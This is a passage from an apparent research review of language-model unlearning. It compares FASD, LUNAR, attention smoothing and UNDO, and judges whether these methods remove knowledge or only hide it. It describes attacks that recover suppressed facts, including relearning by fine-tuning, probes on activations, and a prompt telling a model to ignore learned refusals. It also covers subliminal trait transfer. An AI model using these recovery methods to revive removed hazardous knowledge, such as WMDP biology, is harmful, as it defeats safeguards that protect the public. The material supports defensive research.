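Chen and colleagues conclude that FASD disperses the model's preference for the right answer rather than just hiding it behind a refusal. Their main evidence is a rank analysis of 120 forced-choice questions about the forgotten people. For each question, they ordered the four options by probability and recorded the position of the right one.

| Position of the right answer | Before unlearning | After FASD |
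|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 19 |
| Second | 31 | 36 |
| Third | 11 | 36 |
| Fourth | 1 | 29 |
| Mean | 1.47 | 2.63 |

A random order would give a mean of 2.5. The right answer comes first less often than the expected 30 times, but someone who ruled out the model's first choice and guessed among the other three would still be right only 28% of the time. Chen and colleagues also presented each question four times, with the right answer once in each position. Average accuracy was 27.7%, so the result does not depend on the model favouring or avoiding a particular letter.

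The analysis is careful and shows that the right answer lost its advantage on these questions, but not that the model became unsure. After FASD, the log-probability of the right option was on average 3.7 below that of the best wrong one, a factor of about 40. With the positions balanced, the gap was 2.1, a factor of about 8. The model confidently prefers wrong answers, whereas someone who had never heard of the people in the questions would have little reason to prefer any option.

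All 120 questions also come from the forget set, which supplied the training data. MLLMU-Bench has a separate test set with reworded questions and altered pictures of the same people. On that set, the FASD model still answered 40.00% of questions correctly, down from 60.83% before unlearning. It kept about 42% of its accuracy above chance, even though it was free to refuse. The word overlap between its open answers and the true answers fell only from 35.4 to 32.9, compared with a drop from 61.3 to 8.0 on the forget set. Refusals would share few words with the true answers, so the model was probably still giving answers to many of these questions.

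The altered pictures may be the reason, because accuracy stayed at 3.9% when Chen and colleagues reworded the forget-set questions but kept the original pictures. The student may have learned to refuse when given particular images, much as Snell and colleagues' student learned to rely on the kind of text instead of the index number. The gap varies between models. On the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy on the separate test set fell from 49.2% to 7.5%, but on LLaVA-1.5-7B it fell only from 41.7% to 35.8%.

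FASD also withstood a prompt that told the model to ignore any learned refusals, and a test that supplied the start of the model's reply. According to the paper's appendix, the supplied words were only "The correct answer is:" or a general opening, with no part of the fact, although the paper describes this test as seeding the reply with the target answer. The test therefore does not show what the model does after "The person's name is Jasper", the situation that masking is meant to handle.

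Chen and colleagues ran no tests that changed the model's weights after unlearning, such as a relearning test, so their results can't show whether the facts would return after brief further training, as they did in ELM models. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) have since released software that runs relearning tests and probes on image-and-text models, but the methods they compare don't include FASD or CUSE. A fair relearning test would be unusually easy to set up here because the people in MLLMU-Bench are invented. The original Qwen3-VL-8B, before fine-tuning on their profiles, could serve as a comparison model that had never been trained on facts about them.

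## Ignorance targets set inside the network

In the methods described so far, a prompt makes the teacher ignorant, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's output. A developer can instead define ignorance by what happens inside the network. LUNAR copies the internal state of a model that is declining to answer a question. Attention smoothing creates a teacher by making the model's attention less concentrated on particular words. Other researchers have examined the layers of unlearned models to see whether the answer is still encoded there.

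### Moving activations towards a refusal

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, start with two sets of prompts. One is the forget set. The other is a reference set of questions that the model already declines, either because they are harmful or because they ask about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries and creatures. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other:

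r = mean a₀(reference) − mean a₀(forget)

Here a₀ is the original model's activation. Adding r to the activations for a forget-set question moves them to the region where the model normally declines. Training makes this shift permanent with two losses, one for each kind of question:

Forget: ‖ a(x) − (a₀(x) + r) ‖

Retain: ‖ a(x) − a₀(x) ‖

The student's activation a(x) should match the shifted activation on forget-set questions and stay unchanged on all others. In its basic form, LUNAR changes a single matrix, the down-projection in one layer's feed-forward block. In Llama-2-7B this matrix has about 45 million parameters, less than 1% of the model.

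To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues compare the model's replies with sentences such as "I apologize that I don't have access to this information". They favour layers that lead to similar wording and penalise layers that lead the model to give an unrelated reason for not answering, such as danger. The target is internal, but the choice of layer depends on how the model words its replies.

Adding the same vector r to every activation preserves the differences between them. Suppose that each activation has only two numbers. A question about Harry's owl gives (2, 1), one about his best friend gives (2, 3), and the reference questions average (6, 2). The forget-set average is (2, 2), so r is (4, 0), and the shifted activations are (6, 1) and (6, 3). Both now have the first number typical of a refusal, but the second number still distinguishes the two questions. A student that met this target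 perfectly would decline to answer but keep, at that layer, whatever information about the answers was in the differences between activations.

### How well LUNAR works

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on PISTOL, a set of 20 invented contracts with 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned models on all the contracts and then tried to make them forget one. The table gives the percentage of words in the correct answers that appeared in the models' replies.

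| Model | Forgotten contract, retrained without it | Forgotten contract, LUNAR | Other contracts, LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.1 | 0.7 | 92.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 26.1 | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 33.0 | 1.7 | 94.3 |

The retrained models overlap more with the forgotten contract because they guess. Asked for the contract's date, "06-02-1998", the retrained Llama model gave a date in 2002, while the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date. Shen and colleagues count the guess as a fault, and their main score combines low overlap on the forgotten contract with high overlap on the rest. On Llama, LUNAR does more than four times better than retraining by this score. LUNAR is better at declining to answer, but only the retrained model never learned the contract.

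The reference set also affects what kind of state the student copies. For facts learned in fine-tuning, such as the contracts, harmful prompts worked better than questions about imaginary things. Shen and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models are often worse at admitting a lack of knowledge. The more effective target for the contracts was the state of a model refusing a harmful request, but Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal direction, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. For common facts from the original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, both reference sets reduced the overlap to zero on all three models.

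*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later compared LUNAR with retrained models using forget quality, a p-value that is near 1 when no difference is detectable. LUNAR scored 0.08 on PISTOL with Llama-2-7B. The test used only 20 questions about the forgotten contract, so a value that low suggests a substantial difference. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, LUNAR scored 0.62 for 2 forgotten authors and 0.16 for 20. The paper promotes a competing method, but LUNAR's first author worked on the study, so a poor implementation of LUNAR is unlikely to explain the low scores.

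### Trying to undo the shift

Shen and colleagues ran four robustness tests on a version of LUNAR that edits several layers. The table shows the percentage overlap with the correct answers about the forgotten contract.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.7 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Skip the edited layers | 11.7 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| Subtract r from the activations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
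| Round the weights to 4 bits | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Reword the questions | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rounding test matters because some unlearning methods change the weights so slightly that rounding cancels the change. LUNAR makes large changes to a few weights, and rounding left these mostly intact.

The first two attacks are less informative. With the edited layers skipped, the Llama model gave an interest rate of "22222222%" and named 1982 as the contract's governing jurisdiction. A network with missing layers may write nonsense whether or not it has kept the facts. Shen and colleagues don't report how the original model answers with the same layers skipped, so it's unclear whether the low scores come from lost facts or from the missing layers.

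If training had produced a clean shift, subtracting r should have restored the original answers, but it didn't. Shen and colleagues suggest that training never reaches the target exactly, and that a small error is enough to spoil a precise fact while leaving a refusal intact. If so, the attack failed because it was imprecise, and an attacker who trained a correction instead of subtracting a fixed vector might do better. Shen and colleagues did not test further training.

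### Blurring the model's attention

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* describes a teacher that receives no instruction at all. In a language model, attention lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Each earlier token gets a score for its relevance, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers divide the scores by a temperature τ:

Attention(Q, K, V; τ) = softmax( QKᵀ / (τ√d) ) V

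Q holds the queries, which represent the information relevant to each position. The model compares them with the keys in K, each of length d. V holds the information to be passed on. At temperature τ = 1 the model works normally, and a higher temperature makes the attention weights more even.

Suppose the model is about to continue "Harry's owl is called", and one attention head gives the four words scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. These numbers are invented and already include the division by √d.

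| Earlier word | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 2.3 | Weight at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry's | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| owl | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| is | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| called | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

To recall "Hedwig", the model has to combine "Harry's" with "owl". These two words together receive 96% of the attention weight at τ = 1 and 79% at τ = 2.3. The weaker signal then passes through many more layers, each with its own blurred attention. Blurring affects function words such as "is" or "the" less, because they fit many different contexts and so depend less on any particular earlier word.

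The researchers tested this explanation on TOFU. They had GPT-4o mark the words in each answer that carried the facts, then measured how the teacher's probabilities changed as the temperature rose. The probability of factual words fell much more sharply than that of function words. Blurring only layers 6 to 8 produced this difference, and a teacher made this way worked almost as well. ELM's adapters also worked best in early layers.

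The paper includes a proof that some temperatures remove facts and keep the text fluent. The proof assumes that factual words need focused attention, that function words don't, and that forgetting sets in at a lower temperature than gibberish, so support for the claim comes mainly from the experiments. To choose a temperature, the researchers raise it until the teacher produces gibberish, which nearly always happens above 4, and then search below that point. They used 2.3 for all the TOFU tests.

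The student has normal attention and learns to match the blurred teacher's probabilities at every token of the forget-set answers. A second loss preserves the student's predictions on other texts. The table shows results for the version that uses KL divergence as this second loss. The scores measure overlap with the original text or the correct answers.

| MUSE test | Original | Retrained | Attention smoothing |
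|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall of forgotten news | 57.9 | 20.2 | 8.8 |
| Questions on forgotten news | 64.4 | 32.8 | 46.8 |
| Questions on other news | 55.5 | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| Word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books | 99.7 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Questions on the Harry Potter books | 47.1 | 30.3 | 28.6 |
| Questions on related material to be kept | 69.1 | 68.7 | 62.5 |

On questions about Harry Potter, the student scores almost the same as the retrained model. On questions about the news, it keeps nearly half of the original model's advantage over the retrained one, even though it reproduces less of the text.

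MUSE also measures how easily an observer can tell from a model's probabilities that it trained on a text. The retrained model scores 0 on this scale. For the Harry Potter books, the original model scored −57.3 and the student −51.0. The student's answers had changed a great deal, but an observer could still tell from its probabilities almost as easily that it had trained on the books.

When the model had to forget 20 TOFU authors, only 6% of its replies about them still implied the true answer. Forgetting them also made its replies about the remaining authors much worse, with only 55% implying the true answer. That share was 83% with a method that trains the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens.

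In the WMDP experiments, the target is fully internal. The student learns to match the blurred teacher's activations at layer 7, and training updates only the feed-forward parts of layers 5 to 7. On Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy fell from 64.3% to 32.1% and computer security accuracy from 44.8% to 31.7%, while MMLU accuracy fell by one point. RMU, which uses a random direction as its target, did about as well in biology and better in computer security, lowering accuracy to 28.2%. The blurred target had no clear advantage over a random one on this test.

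### A blurred expert or a pretended novice

A blurred teacher avoids several problems of role-play. It doesn't depend on following an instruction, and nothing prompts it to adopt a beginner's tone or mention novices. Blurring also applies equally at every token, so it doesn't weaken once an answer has begun, as the instruction to refuse did for one of Pang and colleagues' teachers. The teacher might still be able to predict the rest of an answer from a long enough piece of it.

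Its output is also more like that of an uninformed speaker. For a TOFU question about which author was born in Astana on a certain day in 1952, the student gave "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch" instead of the correct answer, Nikolai Abilov. This is a fluent, confident invention, much like the retrained model's wrong date for the contract. A developer who wants honest refusals would have to train the model to give them separately, which the researchers also did successfully.

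However, a blurred model does not closely resemble one that never learned the books, because blurring damages reading as well as recall. The model must focus on an earlier word to repeat a name the text has just supplied, so blurring makes it worse at a task that needs no knowledge of the books. Any fact it can recall without sharp attention will also remain in the target.

For isolated facts such as names and dates, the blurred model still seems the better stand-in, since its errors don't depend on the model identifying what to avoid. This judgement is based on how the two methods work, as no experiment compares a blurred model with a novice prompt on the same model and facts. Subjects like biology consist largely of connected explanations, so a target that only weakens associations gives little idea of what a beginner would write.

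### "Pretending to forget"

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (October 2024) made an early attempt to see what happens inside a model that has learned to act ignorant. They put a word between two special markers at the start of a prompt and then asked a question. If the marked word was the answer, the model had to reply "forgot". For example, when asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, it should reply "forgot" if "Paris" was marked but answer normally if "Japan" was marked.

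Telling the original models to do this never worked, so the researchers fine-tuned them. On general knowledge questions, which were not part of the training, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answered "forgot" 92.3% of the time when it should have, but it answered only 42.7% of the other questions correctly.

To read the layers, Takashiro and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activation h into scores for tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer l:

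softmax( LN(h_l) W )

LN is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the activation, and W is the matrix that turns the rescaled activation into one logit per token. The result shows which token the model would predict if processing stopped at that layer.

In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared in the middle layers in both cases. "Forgot" became the leading token only in the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. Average probabilities for the other general knowledge questions showed a similar pattern. Takashiro and colleagues concluded that the models "pretend to forget".

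The conclusion is right for these models, but the task almost guarantees it. To decide whether "Paris" is the word to withhold, the model has to work out that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A model that had lost this fact couldn't do the task reliably. The prompt also contains the word "Paris", so some of its probability in the middle layers could come from copying. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because "Paris" also appeared in those layers in the version with "Japan". The models learned to withhold a word when the user's prompt tells them to, which is little evidence about a model trained to lose a fact permanently.

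The researchers also defined a score that counts the layers in which the logit lens ranks the right answer first. When they trained only the last layer, the score was zero or close to it in every test. The earlier layers still had their original weights, so the knowledge must have been there in a form that the logit lens didn't detect.

### Reading permanently unlearned models

Later studies looked inside models that had no switch. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that after unlearning by gradient ascent, the first important word of the correct answer rises rapidly in rank in the middle layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found almost no change in the first two thirds of the layers, followed by a sharp divergence. Both results suggest that these methods mostly block an answer that the network has already computed.

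How well erasure works may depend on which layer is trained. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), training layer 30 left English recall, as measured by the logit lens, unchanged at 29.4%. Training layer 2 damaged the model's handling of other languages. The paper reports that training layer 9 or 16 removed the knowledge, but its evidence comes from the logit lens, which missed knowledge in Takashiro and colleagues' models.

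Kim and colleagues tested more directly where an answer forms. They trained one model on all of TOFU's authors and another on all but 10. While the second model processed a question about one of those 10, they replaced its activation at the current position in one layer with the first model's, then let the second model finish the computation. The second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, since many are ordinary words, and 100% with the first model's activation.

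The transplant worked even from intermediate layers, which matters because a transplant into the last layer would succeed almost by definition. At those intermediate layers, the activation already contained the next token, and a model that had never learned the fact could read it out. The layer at which this happened varied widely between tokens, so LUNAR's edit at one fixed layer will come after some answers have formed and can only interfere with reading those answers out.

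Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a probe to generate whole answers from the activations at a given layer. The probe is a copy of the model's output matrix, trained on some forget-set questions and tested on others. One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. A year is easy to guess, so this example proves little by itself, but the researchers found substantial leakage across several methods and all three benchmarks they used.

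RMU had passed earlier tests with linear probes, but the new probes recovered content it was meant to remove from the model's activations. A linear probe can fail because unlearning has disturbed the ranking of four options at one position, even if the activations still contain enough information to write out the answer.

### Whether an internal target is better evidence

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact that its last activation still contains. Suppose that the activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that only two tokens are possible. The logit for "Hedwig" is h₁ + h₂ and the logit for "Max" is 2h₁ + h₂. Changing h₂ changes both logits equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. If h₁ is 1, the model gives "Max" a probability of 0.73 whatever h₂ is. The network could set h₂ to 5 when the true answer is "Hedwig" and to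 −5 when it is "Max", so the answer could be read from h₂. The proof doesn't show that training produces such an arrangement, but it does show that a changed output isn't enough to prove that the fact is gone from the activation.

An internal target has the same problem, even though it applies before the output. Training constrains only the property that the loss measures, and the network can keep the fact in some other form. LUNAR's loss trains toward a shift that leaves the differences between questions intact. Kim and colleagues' own method, TULIP, makes the activation perpendicular to the vector that represents the answer token, at the layer where that answer forms. This removes what the logit lens measures, so the logit lens can't serve as an independent check. The fact could survive along another direction and reach the output by a different route.

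Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, makes such detours harder by training the model against probes at several layers that keep learning to find the answer. This gives better evidence than a fixed target, but it covers only the kinds of probe used. After brief further training, a PARS model scored 19% lower on knowledge of the forgotten news than a model trained with a method designed to resist such training, though some of the knowledge still came back.

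Evidence of removal therefore has to come from a test that played no part in the training, with a model that never learned the facts for comparison. Setting the target inside the network does not by itself make the evidence stronger. Even with such a test, finding an answer in the activations is more informative than failing to find one. The linear probes found almost nothing in ELM's activations, yet later ELM models regained most of what they had lost.

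Kim and colleagues' transplant would be a good test of whether an unlearned model still forms the right answers internally. A researcher could put activations from the unlearned model into a model that never learned the facts. If the second model then answered correctly, the unlearned model would still be forming the answers, whatever it output. A failed transplant would be weaker evidence that the facts were gone, because the second model can use only activations in a familiar form, and a little training might be enough for the unlearned model to produce the facts again.

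## Does matching an ignorant model's outputs remove the knowledge?

Whether a developer sets an ignorance target at the output or inside the network, the case that it removes knowledge rests on the same argument:

1. The target is what an ignorant model would say.
2. The student learns to say the same.
3. A model that says what an ignorant model says is ignorant.

The first two steps often fail in practice because prompted teachers leak the knowledge and students can learn to give ignorant answers only to questions like those in training. A better teacher and more varied training texts could reduce these problems. Neither would help if the last step is false, because a student could then match an ignorant teacher's outputs perfectly and still have the knowledge.

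### Why equal outputs can come from different weights

Suppose the logit for "Hedwig" exceeds the logits for other names by a × b, where the weight b stores the fact and the weight a passes it on to the output. A model that has learned the name has a = 1 and b = 5, so the gap is 5. A model that never learned it has a = b = 0.1, so the gap is only 0.01.

Training changes each weight a little to reduce the error, which is here half the squared difference between the lead and its target t:

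a ← a − 0.04 (ab − t) b

b ← b − 0.04 (ab − t) a

Training the first model towards ignorance means setting t to 0. A single step gives a = 0 and b = 4.8. The lead and the error are now both zero, so training stops, although b has hardly changed. Setting t back to 5 then shows how fast each model learns the name.

| Model | a | b | Lead of "Hedwig" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the name | 1 | 5 | 5 |
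| Trained towards ignorance | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| The same model after one step of relearning | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Never learned the name | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The same model after one step of learning | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The model that never learned the name needs 17 steps to get halfway, because both weights start small and each changes in proportion to the other. A real network has billions of weights, so many more weight settings give the same outputs, and training that starts from a model that has the knowledge tends to stop at a setting close to where it began.

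### Copying a model that never learned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models. They trained small models from scratch so that the teacher, which they call an oracle, would be truly ignorant. For the language experiment, they trained the original model, which had 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million parameters. The original learned all four operations, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

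The researchers then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on texts that included the Korean or the multiplication and division. One student started as a copy of the original model and the other with random weights. For both, the KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero. Finally, they trained the students and the oracle on the forgotten material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic and English. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point, took the one that restored the most ability.

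The student that started as the original model relearned much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The student that started with random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The paper shows the speeds as curves, without giving a number for the gap.

The attack itself teaches the skill, and even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy in arithmetic, so the evidence is the gap between the models. Differences in the amount of earlier training probably don't explain this gap. In the language experiment, the student that started from random weights had processed twice as much text as the oracle but relearned at about the same rate. The other student had processed even more text, though, and a control model trained on a third language would settle whether that matters. Korean and multiplication are also broad skills, and the results might differ for a single name or date.

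Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap with the invented facts in TOFU, although they compared scores rather than full probabilities. They used RMU to make Llama-3.2-3B forget some of the answers, then measured how readily it reproduced them. The RMU model scored 0.054 and a model retrained without those answers scored 0.064, and the two were about equally useful on other questions. After both models received the same further training on forgotten and retained data, the RMU model scored 0.755 and the retrained model 0.082.

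Relearning is the strongest evidence that a model kept its knowledge when the attack uses none of the forgotten data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), trained image classifiers to forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. Further training on only the remaining pictures raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. The classifiers that recovered must therefore have kept what they had learned from those pictures.

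Siddiqui and colleagues also found that classifiers recovered less when unlearning had moved their weights further from the original. In language models, distance is a poor predictor of recovery. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between the two, compared with −0.78 between recovery and a measure of whether the changes fell on weights that matter only for the forgotten data. Random damage moves weights a long way, but the changes aren't concentrated in those weights.

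Some unlearning methods come close to a retrained model's outputs. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a KL divergence of about 0.1 from a retrained TOFU model for methods meant to restore the model's earlier predictions, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO. Lee and colleagues' students were also close to their oracle, so we can infer little from such closeness about how fast the facts would return. For the same reason, a better novice prompt would not have been enough to prevent the recovery seen in ELM models.

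### Starting the student from fresh weights

Developers of real models have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues make a substitute. They suppress the knowledge in the original model with an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the result into a randomly initialised student of the same design. The teacher still has the knowledge in its weights, but the student is trained only on the teacher's predictions.

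The experiments used three methods to suppress the knowledge: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retained data, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set texts. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the rate of a model trained without the forgotten data. It helped least after RMU in arithmetic, where suppression had worked poorly. The RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

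The MaxEnt teacher's cross-entropy on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 12.4, almost exactly the value for equal probabilities across a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. This is a poor imitation of a reader who knows no Korean, who would still expect Korean characters to follow Korean characters. Yet students distilled from this teacher relearned Korean slowly, while the student that started from weights that already encoded Korean and learned to match a real oracle's outputs relearned it fast. Imitating ignorance accurately is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for removing knowledge.

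Distilling into random weights takes about as many training steps as training the model in the first place. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) reduces the cost by only partly erasing the student's starting weights:

1. **Unlearn.** Suppress the knowledge in the original model.
2. **Noise.** Copy the suppressed model and damage the copy's weights.
3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model on ordinary training text. Stop when it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or after one pass through the training data.

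The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is a set of random starting weights, α sets how much of the suppressed model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α and β both at 1, the student starts afresh. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its random counterpart is 0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, it becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. At these settings the "noise" step mainly shrinks the weights. Changing β made little difference to the results.

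Lee and colleagues score robustness from 0, for a model that relearns as easily as the suppressed one, to 1, for a model as resistant as one trained on filtered data. A larger α raised both robustness and the compute required. The relationship was roughly linear in the language experiment, while in arithmetic the benefit became clear only from about α = 0.55. Reaching a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the compute needed to train the filtered model, and the strongest setting matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of that compute. UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

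*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related method that repeatedly mixes random weights into the model. In informal trials, Lee and colleagues found that adding noise just once allowed faster distillation for the same robustness.

The results on a larger pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B, are weaker. With α = 0.25, the WMDP knowledge came back more slowly, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and the balance between robustness and general ability was no better than that of other methods. Accuracy fell to 37% with α = 0.35 and to 25% with α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute these losses to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. In the small models, repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took 20% to 35% of the original data, which for Gemma would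 be 400 to 700 billion tokens. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that UNDO works well on a model of this size.

A critic commenting on Lee and colleagues' LessWrong post about the work called using 30% of training compute to get half the robustness "brutally expensive". The researchers answered that companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A company that suppresses the knowledge before a distillation it had already planned needs little extra compute.

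### What a fresh student can still learn

Distilling a model into fresh weights removes only the knowledge that the teacher's outputs don't contain. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues suppressed a small model's ability to write stories about trees, then distilled that model into another small one. The student quickly relearned to write about trees because the teacher's predictions still carried information about them.

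Filtering the texts used for distillation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and a developer deletes every sentence about the first but leaves one about the second. When the teacher predicts the name of the city in that sentence, it gives both cities a high probability, so the student learns about both. Lee and colleagues therefore change the teacher's predictions instead.

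*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) isolates this kind of leak by using random inputs with random labels, which a teacher can only memorise. A student trained on the teacher's scores for some of the inputs can also learn the labels of others it never saw. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with 100 weights, the scores on 100 independent examples are enough to solve for all the weights, which determine the classifier's answers to everything else.

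A subtler worry is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that don't mention it. For example, a model trained to like an animal can pass on the preference through lists of numbers. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's lead author argues that fresh weights protect against this because hidden traits pass only between models that share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that shared starting weights are required.

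Starting the student from fresh weights strongly limits hidden transfer but is not guaranteed to prevent it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found much weaker transfer between small models with different starting weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among them. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. These students had already been pretrained, and the traits were preferences rather than facts.

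### Models that never learned the subject

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no unlearning method that reliably matches retraining without the data. So among models of useful size, those trained without the texts from the start come closest to real ignorance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of these models they filtered out texts related to WMDP's biology questions. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter version drops every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the last stage of training, the milder version uses a classifier to restore the harmless ones. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

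The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they also tested biology knowledge without showing the model a list of answers. They scored each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance.

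They then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One such method is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on an unwanted subject. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

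When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, but models with circuit breaking did not. A person who has never studied biology can still find an answer in a passage, so failure on this test suggests avoidance or damage. The same test would be useful for students trained with ignorance targets. A student that has lost the name of Harry's owl should still be able to find it in a passage that says the owl is called Hedwig.

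This ability is also a weakness, because a search tool can supply the information that filtering removed. No defence in the study resisted an attacker who both trained the model on the missing texts and put the answer in the prompt. The researchers also added biology texts rewritten to contain many errors to the training data, but found no clear improvement over filtering alone. These texts often raised the model's biology scores, perhaps because they made it more familiar with the subject.

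Filtering and gradient routing both require a developer to choose the subject before training. Gradient routing confines the subject to a small set of weights during training so that the developer can delete them later. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* recommends a newer method of this kind, Selective Gradient Masking.

### Hosted models and released weights

In a relearning test, the attacker has access to the weights, which most users of a commercial model don't have. If users can reach a model only through an interface, and no practical prompt gets past the suppression, they get no more from it than from an ignorant model. According to *Bitter Lessons*, suppression that takes little compute may be enough in such cases, depending on how serious the risk is. It is not enough for released weights, since anyone can download and retrain the model, and the developer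 can't recall the copies.

The condition about prompts is hard to meet, since reworded questions extracted answers from DUET's student in about a third of attempts. Later training can also bring knowledge back by accident, as it did when Siddiqui and colleagues trained only on retained pictures. A company that updates a suppressed model, or lets customers fine-tune it, would need to retest it each time.

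Relearning tests are useful even for hosted models, because nobody can try every prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether, so no prompt could extract it. They also suggest that a provider could host an ignorant model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

### A novice prompt with fresh weights

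No published experiment appears to have combined a teacher prompted to be ignorant with a student that starts from fresh or noised weights. In DUET, Zhong and colleagues prompt the teacher this way but start the student from the model that has the knowledge. Lee and colleagues use fresh weights but no ignorance prompt. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (November 2026) still lists the two approaches separately.

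The experiment would be easy to design but would take a lot of compute. The teacher would process a large general corpus with the novice prompt in front of every text, and a randomly initialised student would learn to match its predictions without seeing the prompt. The main risk is that the student would learn any fact the novice prompt fails to suppress. MaxEnt's equal probabilities are very different from a novice's predictions, but they reveal much less of the knowledge. A compromise would be to suppress the knowledge with ELM first and use the resulting model as UNDO's teacher.

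Such an experiment would also show whether the teacher leaks knowledge to the student, which tests on ordinary students leave open. In FASD's ablation, the student that learned about the forgotten people only from an ignorance prompt still chose the right answer half the time. Either the teacher had leaked the answers or the student had kept them from its earlier training. A fresh student has no earlier training, so any knowledge it showed beyond that of a model trained on filtered data would have to come from the teacher.
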